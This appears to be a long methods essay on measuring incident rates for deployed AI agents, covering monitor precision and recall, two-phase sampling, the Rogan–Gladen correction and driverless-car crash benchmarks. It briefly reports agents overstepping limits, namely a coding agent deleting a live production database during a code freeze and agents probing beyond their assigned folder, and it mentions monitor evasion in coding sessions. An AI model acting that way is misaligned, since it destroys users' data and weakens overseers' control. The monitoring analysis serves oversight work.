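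False alarms matter less when the true rate is near 2%, as in SWE-chat. The judge marked at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions as severe monitor evasion, so its false-alarm rate on such sessions is unlikely to exceed about 0.13%. The false-alarm rate could be higher on SWE-chat, because sessions with more rules give a judge more to misread, but it would have to be many times higher to account for most of the 1.9% rate there.

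Missed cases are probably the larger problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* explains that the team particularly wanted to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it instructed the judge, Claude Opus 5, to count a case as severe only on strong evidence. While refining the instructions, the team ran them on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. Reading marked cases can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, and at a rate of 2%, 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases. If the judge caught 70% of severe cases, the true rate in SWE-chat would be about 2.7%.

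### How an average hides its mix

The 1.1% for both Transluce collections is an average of two very different rates, and so is the rate for the invented fleet. In 950,000 of the fleet's sessions, the system only answers questions, and 100 incidents occur, a rate of about 0.01%. In the other 50,000, it acts as an agent, using its tools, and the other 100 incidents occur, a rate of 0.2%. Statisticians use the term *strata* for parts of a population whose rates they estimate separately.

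Now suppose that customers start to use the tools more, and agent sessions grow from 5% of the traffic to 30%.

| | Agents at 5% | Agents at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chat sessions | 950,000 | 700,000 |
| Incidents in chat | 100 | 74 |
| Agent sessions | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Incidents with agents | 100 | 600 |
| Overall rate | 0.02% | 0.067% |

The overall rate more than triples, although neither stratum has become more dangerous. Forecasting the second period from the first period's average would give 200 incidents instead of 674.

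The remedy is to weight each stratum's rate by its share of the target population, not by its share of the old traffic. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the measured rates, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the expected shares, then:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

For the second period, this gives 0.7 × 0.0105% + 0.3 × 0.2% ≈ 0.067%. The formula assumes the rate within each stratum stays the same, so it fails if the new agent sessions involve riskier tasks than the old ones. It also can't supply a rate for a stratum that nobody has sampled.

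A change in the mix of traffic can also hide an improvement. If a new version of the system halved both rates while agents grew to 30% of the traffic, the overall rate would still rise from 0.02% to about 0.034%, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The release manager can avoid it by comparing the versions within each stratum, or by replaying the same conversations through both, as OpenAI has done.

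The mix should influence how the analyst draws the sample. A simple random sample of 15,000 sessions would include about 750 agent sessions, with an average of 1.5 incidents among them, which is too few to estimate the rate in this more dangerous stratum well. Drawing 7,500 sessions from each stratum would yield about 15 agent incidents. The two designs estimate the overall rate almost equally well for the current mix, but for a forecast with agents at 30%, the equal split reduces the typical error from about 73% of the rate to about 26%. The analyst must then weight each stratum's rate by its share of deployed sessions, because dividing all the incidents by 15,000 would give about 0.105%, roughly five times the true rate.

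### Variation by subject in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such differences can be in real use. The study examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort users' beliefs about reality, or lead them to make value judgements or take actions that did not fit their own values. The most common severe form, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

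When Sharma and colleagues divided the conversations by subject and counted moderate as well as severe cases, they found approximately these rates:

| Subject | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 8% |
| Society and culture | 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the average rate. Someone building a relationship adviser on the same model should therefore start from the 8% rather than a figure for all of Claude's traffic, if moderate cases matter to them. The 8% and the 0.076% come from the same paper but cover different severities as well as different subjects, so the roughly hundredfold gap between them doesn't show how much riskier relationship conversations are than average.

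Sharma and colleagues multiplied the 0.076% rate by 100 million daily conversations to get about 76,000 severe cases a day for a chatbot of that size. This assumes that its users discuss the same mix of subjects as Claude's. If software development had no severe cases and made up 10% of the chatbot's conversations instead of 40%, and the other subjects kept the same relative shares, the estimate would be 76,000 × 0.9/0.6 = 114,000.

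With about 1,140 severe cases in the sample, the margin of error from sampling is only 6%. The labels are less certain. A small model first filtered out conversations that looked irrelevant. In a test, it kept almost 90% of those rated moderate or severe on any measure, so it may have missed over 10% of severe cases, which is more than the sampling margin. A larger model then rated the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that includes moderate conversations rated as severe. If there were five moderate conversations for every severe one, and the model rated all the severe ones correctly but a tenth of the moderate ones as severe, a third of the conversations it rated severe would be moderate.

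The study also detects potential harm more easily than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. They think their figures for such cases are probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice rarely return to the chat to report it.

Changes in the mix also make trends in their data harder to interpret. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to newer models, and they list a change in who gives feedback as one possible explanation. Users also chose which conversations to give feedback on, so even a steady trend may not hold for all conversations.

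### Crashes per mile

The numerator and denominator of an incident rate have to cover the same population, even for driverless cars, where operators can measure every mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. The incidents also included near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police. The paper urges caution in comparing its rate with the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for US drivers.

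Waymo publishes a much better match. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths the reduction was 95%, and for those in which an airbag deployed it was 82%. The rates for injury crashes by city show why the benchmark must be local:

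| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would shrink their advantage from 90% to 66%, and comparing its Phoenix cars with San Francisco drivers would increase theirs from 71% to 92%. The overall benchmark of 3.77 comes from the reweighting formula, which multiplies each city's human rate by that city's share of Waymo's miles and adds the results.

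Waymo also matches the benchmark within cities. It leaves out freeways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. Quartz (2026) therefore overstates the match when it says the comparison is with human drivers on "identical routes", though it also reports analysts' caveat that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

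Crash rates are comparable only if they count crashes the same way. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would make any fleet look nearly twice as dangerous relative to human drivers. Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

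An operator has an interest in these choices, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared police-reportable crashes of Waymo's cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

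The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If drivers there report fewer minor crashes, the human rate will look too low. Waymo's 90% reduction for San Francisco is based on injuries instead of all police-reportable crashes, and includes later years.

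When a small count of crashes is compared with a very large one, the small count determines the margin of error, and the size of the large one hardly matters. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that Waymo had only 89 crashes, against 24 million for human drivers nationwide. Only 64 of the 89 happened without a human supervisor, and the 68% reduction is based on those. A count of 64 has a margin of about 25%, which is far too small to explain the difference from the about 203 crashes Waymo would have had at the human rate over the same 50 million miles.

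A better objection is that IIHS's count of 64 driverless Waymo crashes depends on its researchers' judgment of which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes they considered. If they wrongly excluded another 64 driverless Waymo crashes, the reduction would be 37% instead of 68%.

Streetsblog USA also criticises the study for counting only collisions, which leaves out driverless cars that block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. It also argues that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard. A stricter benchmark could exclude impaired drivers. Waymo accepts that this comparison could be valuable, but it requires knowing how many miles unimpaired people drive, which is difficult to estimate locally. Comparisons with newer vehicles are possible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under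 Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one based on insurance claims, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles.

Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. The advocacy group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, and concluded that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* disputes this. By its account, Waymo had 3 such crashes in 220 million miles (about 0.014 per million) and the New York fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion (about 0.009 per million). The 95% interval for New York, 0.005 to 0.015, lies inside Waymo's, 0.003 to 0.040, so these counts can't show which rate is higher. For all injury crashes, Waymo's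 rate was 0.71 per million miles and the New York fleet's was 2.15.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its own cities is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, more than 20 times the rate for New York's hired cars, but its benchmark for all injury crashes is less than twice New York's rate. Better driving by New York's professionals is unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger for serious crashes. The two sources probably define or record serious injuries differently. If so, the comparison with New York is weak evidence of whether Waymo's cars or the city's taxi drivers are safer.

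## Estimating the rate over flagged sessions

An operator that can't read 480,000 random sessions can start with the ones its monitor has flagged. In the invented fleet, reviewers find about one incident for every 17 hours they spend reading flagged sessions, while reading random sessions would take 1,250 hours per incident. The flag makes the search 75 times as efficient, but flagged sessions are a poor sample for measuring how common incidents are.

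### What the flagged rate measures

The incident rate over flagged sessions is the monitor's *precision*, the share of flagged sessions that really contain an incident. In the fleet, precision and recall (the share of all incidents that the monitor flags) are:

precision = 150 / 10,000 = 1.5%

recall = 150 / 200 = 75%

The operator can calculate precision from the flagged sessions alone. Recall requires the total of 200, which a real operator doesn't know.

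Suppose the monitor gives every session a score and flags those above a threshold. The table shows the same million sessions at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Flagged sessions | Incidents among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 40% |
| Current | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | 75% |
| Loose | 50,000 | 180 | 0.36% | 90% |

The agent behaved identically in all three rows, but the flagged rate varies by a factor of 22 because of one setting in the monitor. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains that a looser standard always catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. In its example, someone who calls everything with a large red nose a clown will spot all the clowns but will also mistake Rudolph the reindeer for one.

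With the threshold fixed, the flagged rate still depends on the agent's behavior. If the number of incidents doubled to 400 and the monitor still caught 75% of them, it would flag 300 incidents along with about the same number of false alarms, and precision would rise to about 3%. A change in the flagged rate can therefore come from the agent or the monitor, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

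The flagged rate is the right rate for estimating how many investigations the review team will have to do. If the manager expects 20% more traffic of the same kind next month, she should plan for 12,000 flagged sessions and about 180 incidents. At 10 hours each, the investigations would add 1,800 hours to the 3,000 hours of reading.

The rate over flagged sessions is the wrong number for forecasting incidents across the fleet, where it would predict 15,000. It also can't show which of two companies is safer, because the company with the stricter threshold will tend to report the higher rate.

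### Why false alarms dominate

This monitor wrongly flags only 9,850 of the 999,800 sessions without an incident, so its specificity is about 99%. Still, 98.5% of its flags are wrong, because the fleet has 4,999 clean sessions for every session with an incident.

Computer security researchers ran into this problem decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical example. A test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because for every 10,000 people tested, about 100 healthy people test positive and only about 1 sick person does.

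He then imagined a small computer installation that records 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. Only 0.002% of the entries are therefore signs of an intrusion. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(intrusion | alarm) = P(intrusion) × P(alarm | intrusion) / P(alarm)

P(alarm) includes real and false alarms:

P(alarm) = P(intrusion) × P(alarm | intrusion) + P(no intrusion) × P(alarm | no intrusion)

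| False-alarm rate | Intrusions detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions barely changes how far an operator can trust an alarm, but a hundredfold rise in the false-alarm rate makes alarms untrustworthy. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. Axelsson expected officers to start ignoring the system well before false alarms became that frequent.

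He presented his frequency of intrusions as an assumption, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Even with ten times as many intrusions, if a detector caught every one and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, five out of six alarms would still be false. His claim about officers is weaker, because he found no experiments on how many false alarms they tolerate. He relied instead on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that even 50% false alarms would be too many.

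Incidents in the invented fleet are ten times as common as intrusive entries in his logs. But the monitor's false-alarm rate of 0.985% is about a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 that he thought necessary:

precision = (0.0002 × 0.75) / (0.0002 × 0.75 + 0.9998 × 0.00985) ≈ 1.5%

Raising recall from 75% to 100% would increase precision to only 2%, and halving the false alarms would increase it to 3%. For half of all flags to be correct, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm in about 6,700 clean sessions.

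Whether 1.5% is tolerable depends on how much harm an incident does. Seventeen hours of reading is worthwhile if it uncovers a deleted customer database, but not if it uncovers a misnamed file. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for security teams, who waste effort if they respond to every alarm when most are false, but make the detector useless if they ignore the alarms. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

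The absence of a flag can also mislead. In the fleet, 99.995% of unflagged sessions are free of incidents. This is not strong evidence that the monitor works, because a monitor that flagged nothing would score 99.98%, the share of all sessions that are free of incidents. The unflagged sessions still contain 50 incidents, a quarter of the total.

### Getting back to the whole fleet

In general form, the earlier calculation that combined the flagged and unflagged rates is:

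P(incident) = P(incident | flagged) × P(flagged) + P(incident | unflagged) × P(unflagged)

A team that labels only flagged sessions knows P(incident | flagged), and the monitor's logs supply P(flagged) and P(unflagged). But the team has no estimate of P(incident | unflagged), so it can conclude only that the fleet had at least 150 incidents, a rate of at least 0.015%.

Suppose the team reads another 10,000 sessions, chosen at random from the unflagged ones, and finds no incidents. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the unflagged rate is about 0.03%. Over 990,000 sessions, that limit allows for about 297 missed incidents, compared with the 150 the team found. The fleet's total could be between 150 and 447, and the monitor's recall between 34% and 100%.

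If the unflagged sessions contain 50 incidents, about 60% of samples of this size would contain none, and about 30% would contain exactly one. Each sampled session represents 99 unflagged sessions, so the estimate of missed incidents can only be 0, 99 or a higher multiple of 99, none of which is close to the true 50.

### Two-phase sampling

Reading some sessions from both groups is a form of two-phase sampling. Bekmetjev and VanBruggen (2012), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, describe the usual version, in which an imperfect classifier labels every case and a perfect one labels only a subset. In the fleet, the monitor checks all million sessions and people read a sample of them. The estimate is then:

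total incidents = 10,000 × (rate in the flagged sample) + 990,000 × (rate in the unflagged sample)

The team has to decide how to divide its reading. A standard rule, *Neyman allocation*, gives each group a share of the labels proportional to its size times the spread of outcomes within it. For a group of *N* sessions with incident rate *r*, this is:

share of labels ∝ N × √(r × (1 − r))

This is about 1,216 for flagged sessions and 7,035 for unflagged ones, so about 15% of the labels should go to flagged sessions. The next table compares three ways of reading 20,000 sessions to estimate how many incidents the fleet had. The typical error is one standard error.

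| Design | Flagged sessions read | Unflagged sessions read | Typical error in the total | Incidents found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random across the fleet | 200 | 19,800 | 99 | 4 |
| All flagged, plus as many unflagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70 | 151 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,950 | 17,050 | 57 | 45 |

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unflagged group, because each unflagged session that reviewers read represents 58 sessions, compared with three or four for each flagged one. This is the reason to spend 85% of review time on unflagged sessions, although reviewers may object that these almost certainly contain nothing. A purely random sample would need about 59,000 sessions to match the error of 57.

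Neyman allocation is best for estimating the total, but it leaves about 105 of the 150 flagged incidents unread. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) argues that efficiency alone does not always justify a two-phase design, and that part of the design's value can come from finding cases needed for another purpose. Operators usually have to deal with their incidents as well as count them. For those that do, reading all the flagged sessions and an equal number of unflagged ones seems better, even though the typical error rises from 57 to 70.

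The allocation rule also depends on the two incident rates, which the team is trying to estimate, but a small pilot or last month's figures can supply rough values. If flagged sessions take longer to read, they should get fewer labels. The usual adjustment divides each group's share by the square root of the time each label takes, so sessions that take four times as long get half the weight. *Optimal Sampling Strategies for Two-Stage Studies* (Reilly, 1996) derives designs that give the greatest precision for a fixed budget, or the lowest cost for a required precision. When an operator tracks several kinds of incident, the best sample for one may be poor for another. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters* (Yang, Shepherd and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to studies that estimate several quantities at once.

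If the monitor produces scores, the team can give each session a chance of selection that rises with its score, rather than splitting sessions into two groups. The team then weights each labelled session by the inverse of that chance, so a session with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10 sessions, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000.

Online platforms already measure harmful content this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a risk score helps determine which items get labeled but never serves as the label, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) reports that a sample of 10,000 items at Pinterest would include fewer than 200 in each of the higher score ranges, so the company's system draws more items with high scores.

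The weighting works only if every session has some chance of selection. If the team never reads the lowest-scoring sessions, it doesn't know the incident rate among them. If it reads very few of them, one incident with a weight of 1,000 can dominate the estimate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sometimes an operator knows what share of sessions its monitor flagged, and how the monitor did on a test set, but has no labels from the fleet itself. It can then use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It rearranges the earlier formula for the rate that an imperfect judge reports. With the flagged share as the reported rate, the true incident rate *p* is:

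p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The top line removes the expected false alarms from the flagged share, and the bottom line scales up the remainder to allow for missed incidents. With the fleet's exact values, the correction recovers the true rate:

p = (0.01 − 0.009852) / (0.75 − 0.009852) ≈ 0.0002

But a real operator would have only an estimate of the specificity, and even a small error in that estimate changes the result a lot. The table keeps the flagged share at 1% and recall at 75%.

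| Assumed specificity | Estimated incident rate | Estimated incidents in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.135% | impossible |
| 99.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 99.015% (true value) | 0.02% | 200 |
| 99.1% | 0.135% | 1,350 |

A difference of a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate from no incidents to 1,350. Almost every flag is a false alarm, so the correction takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in either can be larger than that difference.

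More testing could narrow the estimate of the fleet's rate to within 50% either way, but it would require labels for about 6.8 million incident-free sessions, nearly seven times the size of the fleet. Two-phase sampling gives a margin of about 57% with 20,000 labels.

The same weakness appears in medicine, even when the condition being measured is much more common. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. An earlier validation study of the test put its sensitivity (recall) at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were consistent with a prevalence anywhere from almost zero to above the uncorrected 5.3%.

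The corrected estimate in that example depends more on one person's test result in another study than on most of the survey. The specificity was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none had, the corrected estimate would be about 5.7%, and if two had, it would be below zero.

Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with a classifier that looked for similar pairs across different reviewers. The classifier's specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so the study set any apparent rate below 3.2% to zero. Because that cut-off is based on only three errors, the right one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. A zero produced this way means that the classifier can't distinguish the rate from its own false alarms, so the true rate may still be above zero.

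### When hand-labelling is better

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, asked when the correction is worth using at all. They considered a team with a fixed number of human labels, which it can use either to measure a judge's error rates or to estimate the true rate directly from a random sample. With many labels, and an unlimited supply of cases for the judge, the corrected judge is at least as precise only if:

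p(1 − p) ≥ [(1 − p) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + p × recall × (1 − recall)] / (recall + specificity − 1)²

For the fleet, the left side is about 0.0002 and the right side about 0.018. The corrected estimate would have about 90 times the variance of plain random reading. At this incident rate and recall, the correction would be worthwhile only if the monitor's false-alarm rate fell from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13,000.

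Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better, and none met the condition. One judge did on an easier benchmark. These tasks favour the correction much more than incident counting does, because the correction's advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%.

Their advice on dividing the labels also needs care. For judges with recall and specificity close to 100%, they give a simple rule based on the share of cases that the judge flags. In the fleet, this rule means labelling about 20 incident-free sessions for every session with an incident, while minimising their full variance formula gives about 1,140. The results differ because the simple rule substitutes the flagged share for the true rate, and in the fleet the flagged share is 50 times the true rate.

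The incidents used to measure the monitor's recall have to come from somewhere other than flagged sessions. If the operator found all its known incidents by reading flagged sessions, the monitor's recall will appear to be 100%. Other sources include customer complaints, random reading and incidents staged by testers, but each has its own bias. Customers can only complain about what they notice, for example, and a staged incident may be easier to detect than a real one.

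Using the monitor's scores instead of its yes-or-no flags can give a more precise estimate from the same labels. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that a method that calibrated a judge's continuous scores gave intervals nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen did. But when the calibration and test sets had different shares of positive cases, the score-based method was off by up to 14 percentage points, while Rogan–Gladen's error averaged less than 0.7 points. An operator can therefore rely on the narrower interval only if it can draw its calibration cases from the same mix as its traffic.

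Even Rogan–Gladen requires recall and specificity to be the same in the test set and the fleet, which is doubtful if the test set contains obvious incidents and the fleet contains subtle ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that, for a judge checked on 288 cases and then applied to 300 others, a larger check would narrow the interval but not remove the assumption that the error rates carry over.

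### Thresholds, new monitors and false trends

Suppose the operator loosens the monitor's threshold, and flags rise from 10,000 one month to 50,000 the next, while the agent and its work stay the same.

| | Before | After | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 10,000 | 50,000 | five times as many |
| Incidents found | 150 | 180 | up 20% |
| Rate over flagged sessions | 1.5% | 0.36% | down 76% |
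| Incidents in the fleet | 200 | 200 | none |

A report could truthfully say that alerts had risen fivefold, that confirmed incidents had risen by a fifth, or that the incident rate among flagged sessions had fallen by three-quarters. A reader would draw a different wrong conclusion about the agent from each statement.

Storing the scores as well as the flags solves this problem, because the operator can apply the old threshold to the new sessions. When the operator introduces a new monitor, it needs to run both monitors on the same sessions for a while. If the old one finds 150 incidents in those sessions and the new one finds 180, the operator knows that a 20% rise in its chart came from the change of monitor.

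A change in the agent can also create a false trend, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose a new version writes longer explanations, which raise the false-alarm rate from 0.985% to 1.085%, so the monitor flags 11,000 sessions instead of 10,000. Both versions cause 200 incidents, but an analyst who applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old specificity will estimate about 1,550 for the new version and may advise the release manager to withdraw it.

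Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed this kind of error on a real benchmark. He compared two language models' accuracy on exam-style questions, using other models as judges and correcting the scores with the judges' error rates on only one of the two. In biology, the worse of the two subjects, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. One corrected comparison then favoured the less accurate model, and its interval excluded any difference in the true direction. In his simulations, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison worse than the raw scores.

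Fiedler recommends checking two things before trusting such a correction. The first is the size of *Youden's J* (recall + specificity − 1), the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error. The second is whether J differs between the systems being compared.

These checks are sensible for benchmarks, where neither right nor wrong answers are rare, but they are not enough for rare incidents. The fleet's monitor has a J of 0.74, higher than any Fiedler measured in his maths and biology tests. In the example of the longer explanations, J changes by only 0.001 between versions, yet the estimate is almost eight times too high.

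Repeating the two-phase sample every month means we don't have to assume that the monitor's error rates are stable. People read sessions from both groups each time, so changes in the threshold, the monitor or the agent's style affect the estimate's precision but not its expected value. In the fleet, that value would be 200 incidents at any of the three thresholds.

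## Estimating the rate over sessions that resemble past incidents

According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025. It did so during a code freeze and despite repeated instructions not to change anything. An operator reading about this will want to know how often its own agent does similar work and how often that work goes wrong.

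The attraction of counting over similar sessions is that they share causes with known failures. An agent can't delete a live database unless it has permission to write to one, and it is more likely to delete something when a user has asked it to tidy up. A session next month that meets both conditions faces a danger that most of the fleet does not. In the invented fleet, the difference is very large:

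| | Sessions | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sessions | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| All other sessions | 998,000 | 140 | about 0.014% |

Sessions that resemble past incidents have about 214 times the incident rate of other sessions. But they make up only one in 500 sessions, so 70% of the incidents happened outside them. A company that monitored only these sessions would miss most incidents.

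Similar sessions can also have different outcomes. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) gave 106 agents the same 20 data-analysis tasks. When two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

### Selecting on the outcome

The rate over similar sessions is misleading if an analyst chooses the features that define similarity after reading the incidents, then counts those same incidents in the rate. The similar sessions then include many incidents partly because the analyst chose the features to match them.

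Suppose, as an extreme case, that the fleet's 200 incidents occurred purely at random, so that no feature predicted them. An analyst sorts the million sessions by hour, language, customer's country and so on, into 10,000 groups of 100. The incidents fall in about 198 of the groups. If the analyst calls a session "similar" when its group has had an incident, the 19,800 similar sessions contain all 200 incidents, a rate of about 1%. That is 50 times the fleet's rate, and the difference comes entirely from the sorting. In the next period, the same groups would have about 4 incidents, or 0.02%.

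More detailed descriptions make the problem worse. With groups of 10 sessions instead of 100, the rate over "similar" sessions would be about 10%. The rate would be 100% if the analyst described every session so fully that each was its own group.

An investigator might try a dozen features, keep the three that best fit the past incidents, and compute the incident rate over sessions with those features. Some of them probably do matter, but the rate will be too high as a forecast because the investigator also kept whatever fit by luck.

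Features used to forecast incidents have to be visible before anything goes wrong, so they can't be part of the outcome. "The agent ran a delete command that nobody had asked for" describes past incidents well, but a session with this feature has already gone wrong. The AI Incident Database's "variant" category is also unsuitable for forecasting. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causative factors, similar harms and the same systems as a known one, so the incident rate among variants is 100% by definition. The category was meant for collecting inputs that had produced harm so that developers could test against them, and it still works for that. OpenAI's tests on prompts that had caused failures before serve a similar purpose.

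### Fixing the features before counting

The remedy is to choose the features from one period and count incidents in another. In the example, the fleet's investigators could read the incidents from an earlier period, write down the two features (write access to a live database and a request to tidy up), and apply them unchanged to the million sessions.

| | Sessions with the features | Incidents | Incident rate |
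|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period, used to choose the features | 1,500 | 75 | 5% |
| Later period, used only for counting | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

The forecast should start from 3%. The 5% rate is correct for the earlier period, but the investigators picked the features because they fitted that period.

The rate may also have fallen because the company repaired something between the periods or because customers started to use the agent differently. To distinguish such changes from luck in the choice of features, the team can split the sessions from the earlier period at random, choose the features on one half and count incidents on the other. If the rate in the other half is also about 5%, the features were sound and something changed later. All of a customer's sessions should go in the same half. Otherwise, a burst of incidents from one customer's faulty permission could fall in both halves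 and make a pattern specific to that customer look general.

The amount of data also limits how many features the team can use. With 60 incidents, the margin of error is about 25%, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 3.8%. If adding a third feature left 200 sessions and 8 incidents, the rate would be 4% with a margin of nearly 70%, which is too wide to tell whether the third feature mattered.

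Jiang and Colditz provide a full example, modelled on medical cohort studies such as the Nurses' Health Study, which recorded whether women smoked and then tracked who had a stroke. In their main experiment, 200 agents each worked through the same 18 tasks in a simulated environment. "Curiosity" meant opening a file in the task folder that the task did not require. "Probing" meant going beyond the assignment, for example by looking outside the folder or inspecting the machine. A written protocol fixed both definitions at the start, and no action could count as both.

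Agents were curious in 834 of the 3,600 tasks and probed in 641. The odds of probing (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 1.96 times as high when the agent had already been curious in that task, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 3.55. A forecaster loses little by using the broad rate for everyone when the ratio is near 2, but the choice of rate matters a great deal at the fleet's ratio of 214.

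Their results also show the risk of tracking a feature in place of the incidents. The share of curious sessions fell from 32% on the first six tasks to 19% on the other twelve, while the share with probing stayed between 17% and 19%. An operator that counted only curious sessions would have reported an improvement.

If curiosity causes probing, Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing it would avoid about a quarter of the probing, though the interval runs from 5% to 38%. The condition is a demanding one. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a measure called the E-value, which gives the strength that a hidden common cause would need in order to explain away a risk ratio *RR*:

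E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

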